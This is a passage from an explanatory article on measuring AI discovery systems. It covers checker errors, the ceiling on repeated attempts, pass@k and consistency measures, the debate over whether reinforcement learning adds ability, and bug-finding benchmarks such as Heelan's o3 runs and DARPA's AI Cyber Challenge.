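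The test sets are small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 true proofs, so a 5% limit allows only one wrongful rejection. The researchers also chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring. In a separate check, they set the threshold with 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 false proofs and 2 of the 50 true ones, while voting could not reject any proofs under the same procedure. OSVerify's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of threshold.

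Every correct proof in Putnam100 was an official solution, and every incorrect one came from an AI model. A checker could therefore improve its score by recognizing who wrote the proof, and the trained validator improved most on this set. The smaller gain on FirstProof-Eval, where the model had no training on similar problems, is probably a better guide to research use.

Extra computing doesn't explain the results. OSVerify used roughly 187,000 tokens (word fragments) per proof on Hard2Verify, but it also beat voting at equal budgets. When both used about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, OSVerify rejected 86% of the false proofs and voting rejected 41%.

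The researchers used weaker models as checkers, gpt-oss-120b for the figures above and GPT-5 mini for a second set, because they wanted to imitate research that is too hard for the checker. The newest models might have solved the problems themselves. The 46% and 57% are therefore poor predictions for a stronger checker. GPT-5 mini already rejected 82.9% of the false Hard2Verify proofs by voting, and OSVerify raised that only to 85.7%. The gain on FirstProof-Eval was larger, from 42.6% to 60.0%. A stronger model will probably gain little from the split on problems within its reach and more on problems near its limits.

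The team did try frontier models in case studies. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The paper doesn't report how many of OSVerify's other objections the experts dismissed, so the cases show that it can find subtle errors but not how often it raises false alarms. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived correction, so a filter that rejected papers for any real mistake would have discarded 11 sound results. The validator therefore has to judge how serious an error is.

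### Asking more judges

A cheaper option is to run the same checker more times or to use several checkers. This removes random errors but not errors that recur across runs or checkers. On FirstProof-Eval, voting rejected 35.6% of false proofs with both 16 and 64 votes.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the accepted answers became slightly less reliable overall.

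On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same nine verdicts increased the share of questions for which the system submitted a right answer by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts. Voting amplifies the majority view, so it helps when only a minority of judges accept a wrong answer. Human panels may be more varied. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the comments of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

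### Why more attempts stop helping

Many AI systems keep trying until an attempt passes a check. Extra attempts do no harm if the checker never passes a wrong answer, which is nearly true of Lean when the formal statement is right. But when a checker sometimes passes wrong answers, each new attempt is also another chance for one to get through.

Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right with probability q. The checker accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability f, and the system submits the first answer that passes. One attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = q × r. It is accepted, right or wrong, with probability s = a + (1 − q) × f. After up to N attempts, the chance that the system has submitted a right answer is

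(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the precision of the accepted answers, which N doesn't affect. The second is the chance that anything has passed, which approaches 1 as N grows. Their product therefore approaches the precision but can't exceed it.

For q = 10%, r = 100% and f = 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the system submits a right one |
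|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 30 | 96% | 68% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% |

After 30 attempts the system has almost certainly produced a right answer, but it often stops at a wrong one first. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are right, the ceiling is 17%. Real data show a similar gap. Iyengar shows that one small model, given enough attempts, produced a right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, while the accuracy from choosing its most common answer stayed near 43%.

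A system that only guesses will also get some candidates past a fallible checker, so the number of passes is weak evidence of competence until somebody has measured the checker's errors.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used short programming exercises from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP, to argue that this ceiling exists. They used the collections' standard tests, which miss some bugs, as the checker, then ran much more thorough tests to determine whether the programs that passed were correct. Programs from weaker models more often passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. For many of these models, the ceiling was below the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up.

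Later work doesn't contradict this, though it appears to, because it measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, not the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar found that this false-positive rate rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are presumably closer to correct programs, so simple tests catch fewer of them. But a strong model also makes fewer mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time and has the 31% rate, about 3% of its passing programs will be wrong, compared with about 12% for a model that is right 10% of the time and has the 1.5% rate.

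Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program that passes does harm. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free.

This is because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. An attempt succeeds 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% on a hard one, and the tests reject three-quarters of wrong programs. The first attempt yields a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one that passes 11% of the time. If the tests reject it, the task is probably hard, so the figures for the second attempt are 26% and 19%. For the third, they are 15% and 21%. Someone who loses as much from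 a wrong program as they gain from a correct one should stop after two attempts. If the loss is more than about five times the gain, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

The exact stopping points come from 2024 models and unusually weak tests. For some models, wrong passes grew much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not explain why. They also assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. Real checkers sometimes do, and without a second try that correct program is lost. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repairs faults in real software. With one attempt per fault, submitting every repair fixed 32.5% of the faults, while submitting only the repairs an AI checker approved fixed 25.1%.

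A system can sometimes raise the limit that imperfect checking puts on accuracy by submitting the candidate with the highest score instead of the first to pass. Its accuracy then depends on how often the very highest-scoring candidates are right. On MATH-500, choosing by a combined score from many checkers gave a right answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the AI judges. On GPQA, the combined score gave a right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows mathematically that generating more candidates can make the final choice worse. If the scores of wrong answers vary enough, a large batch will tend to include a wrong answer that outscores every right one.

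A better checker won't help if the system never proposes good candidates. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) tested progressively stricter checkers in two domains, with the analysis fixed in advance. Stricter checkers caught more of the candidates that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, but the language models' discoveries did not measurably improve. The best random candidate beat the best one from a language model about half the time, so the models were doing little better than guessing in those domains.

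### False discoveries in a growing store

When an expert reads every candidate that passes the check, a false one wastes some reading time. A system that learns from its own accepted results may have no such expert. Avestimehr and colleagues analyze a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and the model retrains on the growing set of accepted ones.

In any round, let M be the share of generated candidates that are true and new, and U the share that are false. The remaining candidates are true but already in the store. The checker accepts true candidates at rate r and false ones at rate δ. As long as the same new truth rarely turns up twice in one round, the false share of new entries is approximately

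δU / (rM + δU)

Suppose that half of all candidates are false, and that the checker accepts 90% of true candidates and 1% of false ones. The result depends on how many new truths are still within the model's reach:

| Share of candidates that are true and new (M) | False share of new entries | Value of δ that would keep the false share at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.09% |
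| 0.1% | 85% | 0.009% |

The checker is the same in every row. The new entries get worse because the model has used up the easy discoveries and mostly repeats them, while it produces false candidates as often as before. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Escaping it requires a checker that becomes more exact as new discoveries become rarer.

Retraining can make the damage worse. If a stored error makes the model more likely to generate similar errors, a small advantage compounds. If an entry's probability relative to some undiscovered truth doubles every round, it grows about 1,000-fold in ten rounds. The analysis proves that a truth the model could originally have found may then never be found. Pulling each retrained model back toward a fixed original model limits this drift but does not remove the false entries.

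In this setting, accepting a falsehood is worse than rejecting a truth. The model can generate a rejected truth again, so the error only delays discovery, while an accepted falsehood stays in the store. One-sided verification has the opposite priority. It protects true candidates first because an expert will catch the false ones that remain. OSVerify with its trained validator still passed 38% of the false proofs in FirstProof-Eval, which may be tolerable if an expert reviews the results but would be disastrous if OSVerify alone decided what a model trains on.

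NOVA treats retraining as a simple shift in probabilities instead of simulating a neural network. It also counts a false candidate every time the checker accepts it but a true one only once, which overstates the contamination if the store removes duplicates. Even so, the risk seems worth taking seriously, because few research systems have an outside check. Ding and colleagues found nine closed-loop systems in their sample. Only one had external validation of its results, and that system predates language-model agents.

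## Benchmarks with known answers and the pass@k measure

A benchmark with known answers avoids most of the work of checking, because a program can grade thousands of attempts. Researchers can then count how often the model failed instead of guessing. But they usually report the results as pass@k, which gives a model full credit for a problem if at least one of k attempts is right, however many of the others are wrong.

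If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark score is the average of this over all the problems. At k = 1, the score is ordinary accuracy. The earlier formula for repeated attempts reduces to this one when the checker never makes a mistake.

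Nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Making exactly k attempts gives only one yes or no per problem, which varies a great deal from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, used a steadier method. They made n attempts at each problem, with n larger than k, and counted the number c that were right. Then they calculated how often a random selection of k attempts from the n would include a right one. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then C(n − c, k) of those selections contain only wrong attempts, and the estimate is

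1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. If a model gets 2 of its 200 attempts right and k is 100, the chance that a random selection of 100 attempts leaves out both correct ones is 100/200 × 99/199, or 24.9%. The model's pass@100 score on this problem is therefore about 75%, though 99% of its attempts were wrong.

Putting the observed 1% into the simpler formula gives only 63%. The two results are compatible because a model whose true rate is 1% won't get exactly two right every time. It will sometimes get none, one or three right, and the estimator of Chen and colleagues then gives 0%, 50% or 88%. Over all possible outcomes, that estimator averages 63%, the correct value, while the simpler formula averages about 55%.

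Both calculations assume the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. An agent that edits files or keeps notes between attempts breaks the assumption.

### When pass@k is the right measure

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. The coin-flipper has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The specialist always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at k = 1, but at k = 10 the coin-flipper scores 99.9% and the specialist still scores 50%.

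Which model is better depends on how the ten answers are used. If a checker can reliably pick out the right one with negligible effort, the coin-flipper solves almost everything, and pass@10 describes its usefulness correctly. Chen and colleagues likewise describe pass@k as the score a model gets when an oracle selects the best of its k answers.

The Codex results show how much the oracle contributes. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the 164 HumanEval exercises with one program each. With 100 programs per exercise and the tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A programmer would therefore have gained about 7 points from the extra 99 programs without tests, compared with about 40 with them. Imperfect tests reduce the second gain, as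 explained earlier.

Since pass@k doesn't penalize wrong attempts, a developer can also raise it by making the model's output more random. This randomness is controlled by a setting called temperature. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. More variety makes sense in a search with a good checker, but not for a user who sees only one answer.

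Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, treats a low pass@1 with a high pass@k as a sign that the model can produce correct solutions but is unlikely to do so on any single attempt. Guessing could also explain this pattern.

### What guessing would score

Earlier researchers found that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH competition problems with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000 attempts. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (*Keep Guessing?*, 2025) suspected that the increase reflected little mathematical ability, because a fairly small set of common answers covers much of the benchmark.

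They tested the idea with a baseline that doesn't use the question. It lists the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set, and a problem counts as solved if its answer is on the list. A list of 1,000 answers solved 73% of the same 128 problems, so Pythia-160M did worse than the list even with ten times as many attempts.

To credit models only for what they add to guessing, Yona and colleagues rescaled each model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt:

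(model's coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, reached 97% with 1,000 attempts. It gained 24 of the 27 points available above the guessing baseline, for a rescaled score of 0.89. All eight Pythia models, including one with 12 billion parameters, had rescaled scores below zero.

The researchers also read ten solutions in which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one problem, two boys cycle toward each other, and the model had to find how far one of them had ridden. It arrived at the equation 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happens to be the correct distance.

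Even for Llama-3-70B, most of the 1,000 attempts added little. Ten attempts followed by 990 common answers from the list covered 91% of the problems. On a set of factual questions, the list eventually overtook the models. The comparison somewhat favors the list, because it never repeats an answer and a model often does. But a model competent at these questions should still do better than a list of answers chosen without regard to the question.

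How easily a task's answers can be guessed depends mainly on how many plausible answers there are. In one set of probability problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, the answers took only 30 different values, so picking among them at random would score 97% at k = 100. Answers to the AIME, an American high-school competition that AI researchers use heavily, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random picks would score 64% at k = 1,024.

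A program that must pass a good set of tests is much harder to get right by luck, because it must give the right output for every input tested. The same goes for a formal proof. Some tests of agents are similarly strict. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets 507 business tasks and compares the final state of a database with the expected one, so an agent fails if it makes a wrong change alongside the right one.

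### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Guessing also complicates a dispute about how models learn. Developers start with a base model, which has learned mainly from text, and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Accuracy on single attempts usually rises, but researchers disagree about whether the model has gained new abilities or just produces more often what it could already produce occasionally.

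Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

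The distribution of success rates explains the crossing. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. Training made the model less like the coin-flipper and more like the specialist. The base model could also solve nearly every AIME problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

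Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that base models often reach right answers by faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts only the d attempts in which both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct, and uses d in place of c:

1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

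A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each solution several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to k = 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets because the base model could already solve most of their problems within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

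Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and inspected by hand the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where a correct answer is most likely to be luck. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, the base model did so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

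Six problems are too few to settle the question, and the small model used as a judge is too unreliable to settle it, since its repeated verdicts sometimes conflicted. The programming results are better evidence for Yue and colleagues, because guessing hardly helps on programming problems. However, Wen and colleagues cite another trained model that kept its lead on newer programming problems.

Later work has not ended the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model before this training solved all 29. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, which is too often to be explained by lucky guesses. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out existing ability, but that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

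*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes more bluntly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. In its example, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is equivalent to one problem in 30, which seems like weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for knowledge agents. After three rounds of training, its agent scored higher with the better of two attempts than the base model did with the best of sixteen. But sixteen is a small number of attempts, since many base models in Yue and colleagues' comparisons caught up only after tens or hundreds.

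*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as one that lets the trained model solve a problem the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts. This definition is part of the trouble, because no finite test can establish that the base model would never succeed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so almost no ability is new if attempts are unlimited. For someone paying for the attempts, raising a success rate from one in a million to one in ten is as good as a new ability, because they would never have paid for a million attempts.

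Reinforcement learning also runs into a practical obstacle when every attempt at a problem fails, because there is no success to make more probable. Yu shows that rewarding a model for pass@k directly doesn't help, because this only multiplies the ordinary training signal by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), and the measured signal is zero when no attempt succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a little guidance from a teacher on problems just beyond its reach, until some attempts succeed. With this method, pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary training.

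Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, though longer training or outside help can extend the range of problems it can solve in practice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, along with the change in pass@256 from before to after training. This is sound advice if the answers are hard to guess.

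### Measures that reward consistency

Researchers have proposed several measures that depend on how often a model succeeds, as well as on whether it ever does. To compare them, suppose that three models make 20 attempts at each of 100 problems. The coin-flipper is right in 10 of 20 attempts at every problem. The specialist is right in all 20 attempts at 50 problems and in none at the others. A guesser is right in one of 20 attempts at every problem. (Real counts would be less regular.)

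| Measure | Coin-flipper | Specialist | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| pass@10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| pass^10 | under 0.001% | 50% | 0% |
| G-Pass@10, at least half right | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| G-Pass@10, at least 80% right | 1% | 50% | 0% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Bayesian mean and standard deviation | 50% ± 1.0 | 50% ± 0.4 | 9.1% ± 0.6 |

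At k = 10, pass@k gives the specialist and the guesser the same score. Every other measure in the table separates them.

**All k correct.** *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a true success rate p it is p^k, and the estimate from a sample is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The measure suits a company that needs an agent to handle every refund correctly. Its scores can differ greatly from pass@k scores. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of tasks, and all three times on only 31%.

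The pass^k score depends heavily on k. An agent that is right 99% of the time scores 90% at k = 10 and 37% at k = 100. Pass^k also gives almost no credit for rare successes, which makes it a bad measure of discovery, where finding a valid proof once in 50 attempts is enough.

**G-Pass@k.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, relax the requirement. Their measure is the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts is right. If m is τ × k, rounded up, the estimate is the sum over j, from m to the smaller of c and k, of

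C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

G-Pass@k equals pass^k when the threshold τ is 1 and becomes pass@k as τ approaches zero. Its average over thresholds above one half is called mG-Pass@k. Liu and colleagues sampled 48 attempts per problem on a set of competition and examination questions. DeepSeek R1 scored 81.1% when it always chose its most probable next word, and 69.5% when all 16 sampled attempts had to be right. OpenAI's o1-mini had an average accuracy of 74.1%, but scored 48.3% when all 16 attempts had to be right.

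The evaluator now has to choose both k and τ, and the choice can change the ranking. In the table, the coin-flipper beats the specialist if five of ten attempts must be right but loses badly if eight must be. The measure also requires many attempts, since Liu and colleagues recommend at least 3k per problem.

**Cover@τ.** Dragoi and colleagues drop k altogether. Cover@τ is the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ:

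Cover@τ = (number of problems with c/n ≥ τ) / (number of problems)

Pass@k is provably a weighted average, over all thresholds τ, of Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. The weight is k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%, so a high pass@100 can come almost entirely from problems that the model rarely solves.

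The required success rate affects both the reinforcement-learning dispute and ordinary rankings. On the harder version of the probability problems, the base model did well at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage dropped sharply when Dragoi and colleagues required a success rate of 2.5%. On an integration task, the training method with the best pass@1 (59.7%) ranked third at a threshold of 80%.

The drawback of Cover@τ is its sharp cutoff. A model with a 79% success rate on every problem scores zero at τ = 0.8, and a few lucky attempts can push a problem's measured success rate over the threshold. Like pass^k, Cover@τ at a high threshold does not count rare successes that a good checker would make useful.

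**Bayesian estimates.** Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, return to average accuracy and add a measure of uncertainty. Before any attempts, they treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c right answers in n attempts, the estimated success rate on a problem is

m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

The model's score is the average of m over the M problems, and its standard deviation is

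√(sum of m(1 − m) over all problems) / (M × √(n + 3))

Evaluators should name a winner only when the difference between two scores is large compared with their combined uncertainty. In the example, a lead of about two points over the coin-flipper would be enough for 95% confidence in the ranking.

Such caution is useful because rankings can change with a few more runs. On the project page for *Don't Pass@k*, the researchers recall that they ranked 11 models after eight attempts per problem and saw the order change after a ninth. In their experiments on one competition, a ranking by pass@k took about 70 attempts per problem on average to match the final order, and the Bayesian ranking took about 44. But the final order was based on average accuracy, which pass@k does not measure, so part of pass@k's disagreement with it may be legitimate.

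The Bayesian score is the same for the coin-flipper and the specialist because their averages are equal. It also overstates the success rates of weak models when n is small. The guesser's 5% becomes 9.1%, and a model that failed all 2,000 attempts would score 4.5%. With one attempt per problem, as in Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points, a model that never succeeded would score 33%. Models would still rank in the same order as by average accuracy, but the score would be useless as an estimate of how often a model succeeds. Hariri and colleagues let evaluators replace the starting assumption with results from related models, which would reduce this problem.

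For discovery with a reliable checker, pass@k is still the most relevant of these measures, provided k is a number of attempts someone would pay to run. Reporting it with pass@1 and a guessing baseline would prevent most misreadings.

### Coverage and precision on the Leipzig questions

None of these measures distinguishes a wrong answer from no answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) recorded the two separately in a mathematics test. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote the test's 100 research-level questions, which had known answers. The rules required each answer to be "unguessable", so that a reader with several guesses should have no realistic chance of answering correctly. The organizers admit that this was sometimes hard to achieve, because several questions had very few possible answers.

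In May 2026 the company Surge AI gave three models 20 attempts at each question, 2,000 attempts per model:

| Model | Answers given | Right answers | Precision | pass@1 | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,389 | 1,043 | 75% | 52% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 832 | 406 | 49% | 20% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,306 | 294 | 23% | 15% | 44 |

GPT-5.5 led on every measure. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an answer from Gemini was more than twice as likely to be right. A mathematician without the answer key would have had to reject 1,012 wrong answers from Claude to learn the solutions to 44 questions, and 426 from Gemini to learn 40.

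Claude's coverage was higher than its precision would suggest because it solved many questions only occasionally. On 19 of its 44 questions, no more than three attempts were correct. GPT-5.5 was right in all 20 attempts on 27 questions, which guessing could hardly explain. Claude's rare successes may be real solutions or lucky ones, and the final answers alone can't show which. A missing answer also doesn't prove that a model recognized its own limits, since many attempts in an earlier round ended in errors or timeouts.

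Some of the known answers were wrong. After reviews by AI models and by the authors, the organizers removed three questions and later corrected the answers to four more, in three cases to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Stump and colleagues note that Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, had to revise 135 of its 350 problems and remove another 12. When the answer key is wrong, a model can lose credit for a correct answer or gain credit for repeating the key's mistake.

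In September 2026 the organizers gave newer models one attempt at each question, this time with web search and usually the ability to run code. GPT-6 Astra solved 91. The best single-attempt result in May, without those tools, was 44. Four questions went unsolved by every newer model, but weaker models had solved two of them in May, when they had 20 attempts at each. The questions had been public since June, and many rely on recent papers that later models may have learned from. Stump and colleagues expect future scores to rise for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, so they present the dated series of results, rather than any single score, as the benchmark's outcome.

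## Tests on software with known bugs

An evaluator can get software with known bugs by planting them in a program or by using a version from before its developers fixed some. Knowing some of the bugs in advance lets the evaluator measure recall. Measuring precision also requires examples without the bug, and the fixed code provides these because it looks almost the same as the old code but no longer contains the bug.

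In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,000 published vulnerabilities in open-source projects, each with its old and fixed code. Besides the usual rates, they calculate *paired accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model reports the bug in the old code and reports nothing in the fixed code. If any report on the old code counted as finding the bug, a program that always printed "vulnerable" would have perfect recall and 50% precision but zero paired accuracy, and flipping a coin for each version would give a paired accuracy of 25%.

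Half of the cases in such a test contain a bug, so a detector's precision will be much higher than on real software, where bugs are rarer. Every file in *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) contains at least one bug, which makes its near-perfect precision meaningless, but its recall figures are useful. On C code, the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the bugs when each file had one, and 39% when each had nine.

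Another problem is that published bugs end up in training data, along with the advisories and code changes that describe them. A model that remembers a disclosure gets the same score as one that works the bug out. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new bugs or testing on unpublished ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested on unpublished bugs in a live program, though they had to build the answer key afterwards by reviewing what the models reported.

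### When a report describes a different bug

Real software usually contains bugs that are missing from the answer key, and a system that finds one may be marked wrong for reporting it. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript programs. The answer key was the output of a scanner that the researchers' employer, Snyk, sells. On one program, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw that the scanner had not reported. The researchers think the flaw is probably real, but they still counted it against the models.

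The opposite error is to credit a system for a bug it didn't find. Sun and colleagues give the example of a function with two bugs of the same type a few lines apart, only one of which is in the answer key. A report of the other bug would have the right function and type, so many benchmarks would credit the system with finding the listed one.

Experts compared 400 model reports with the bugs the models were supposed to find. Counting every report as a hit matched the experts' judgment on 58% of GPT-5.5's reports but only 35% of those from Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model. An AI judge that compared each report with a description of the bug's cause agreed with the experts 66% to 78% of the time. The judge's errors didn't change the order of the four models, so its scores may be good enough for ranking. They are too inaccurate to serve as exact recall figures.

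### Heelan's hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Unusually, he also published how often the model had failed. Heelan had been checking the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and he wanted to know if o3 could find a bug he had already found there. Because he had discovered that bug himself, o3 is unlikely to have learned about it from a published description.

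Heelan gave o3 the same 3,300 lines of code 100 times. It found the bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and he counted 28 false reports. (The counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs contained more than one report.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan took o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but if the two models were equally good, a split of 8 to 3 or wider in o3's favor would still occur about one time in nine.

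o3 did find the bug, but in only 8 of 100 runs. It also made 28 false reports, so its precision was about 22%. Someone who ran it ten times would have had a 58% chance of getting at least one correct report and would have had to read about three false ones.

The short version also leaves out the help o3 received. Heelan selected the code by following function calls to the depth needed to understand the bug. He told o3 which type of bug to look for, explained how the software worked, and asked it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. He didn't report any runs on the repaired code, so the experiment can't show how often o3 would have reported the same bug after it was fixed.

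He then showed o3 about 12,000 lines, including the code for every command the software accepts, and ran it another 100 times. It found the original bug only once. Ten runs would have had a 10% chance of finding it, down from 58% in the earlier test. But among the other outputs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar bug that he hadn't known about, and this became the announced discovery. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

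The new bug needed fixing however many runs it took to find. But the find can't be credited to o3's competence alone, because Heelan knew the code well enough to recognize one good report among dozens of bad ones. The false reports also made it easier to miss useful details in other reports. Some of o3's reports on the first bug correctly described the kind of fix Heelan had proposed as insufficient. He noticed this only when he went back to them, and admitted that with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough to see it.

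### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test with planted bugs was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in August 2025, run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and repair bugs in real C and Java programs without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers wrote most of the bugs by hand, modeling them on old bugs but making them new so that no system could have learned them in training.

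DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs, or 86%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real bugs that nobody had planted. Recall can be calculated only for the planted bugs, because no one knows how many real ones there were to find. DARPA had originally put the number of planted bugs at 70, and correcting it to 63 raised recall from 77% to 86%, with the number found unchanged at 54.

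The 86% is the combined result of all seven systems, and not all of it is due to AI. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary random-input fuzzer, which found 34 of the 63 bugs, though they made its task easier by running it only on the parts of each program that led to a planted bug. It found 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, so the Java results are better evidence of what the AI systems added. Final scores are also a rough guide to competence because several systems broke down, including the second- and third-placed systems, which stopped working partway through the competition.

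DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost per successful submission, not per bug, according to AIxCC's closing presentation. A submission could be an input that triggers a bug, a repair, a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. Several teams could earn credit for the same bug in several of these ways. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different bugs, planted and real, including the cost of the repairs.

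**The accuracy multiplier.** The scoring guide that AIxCC (2025) issued to the teams reduced the points for each challenge according to the share r of submissions that were accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

An input that failed to trigger a crash counted as inaccurate, as did a repair that fixed nothing. Repeating a valid crash did not. To see how the rule works, suppose that every correct submission is worth two points and ignore the deduction for late ones:

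| Team | Correct | Wrong | r | Multiplier | Score |
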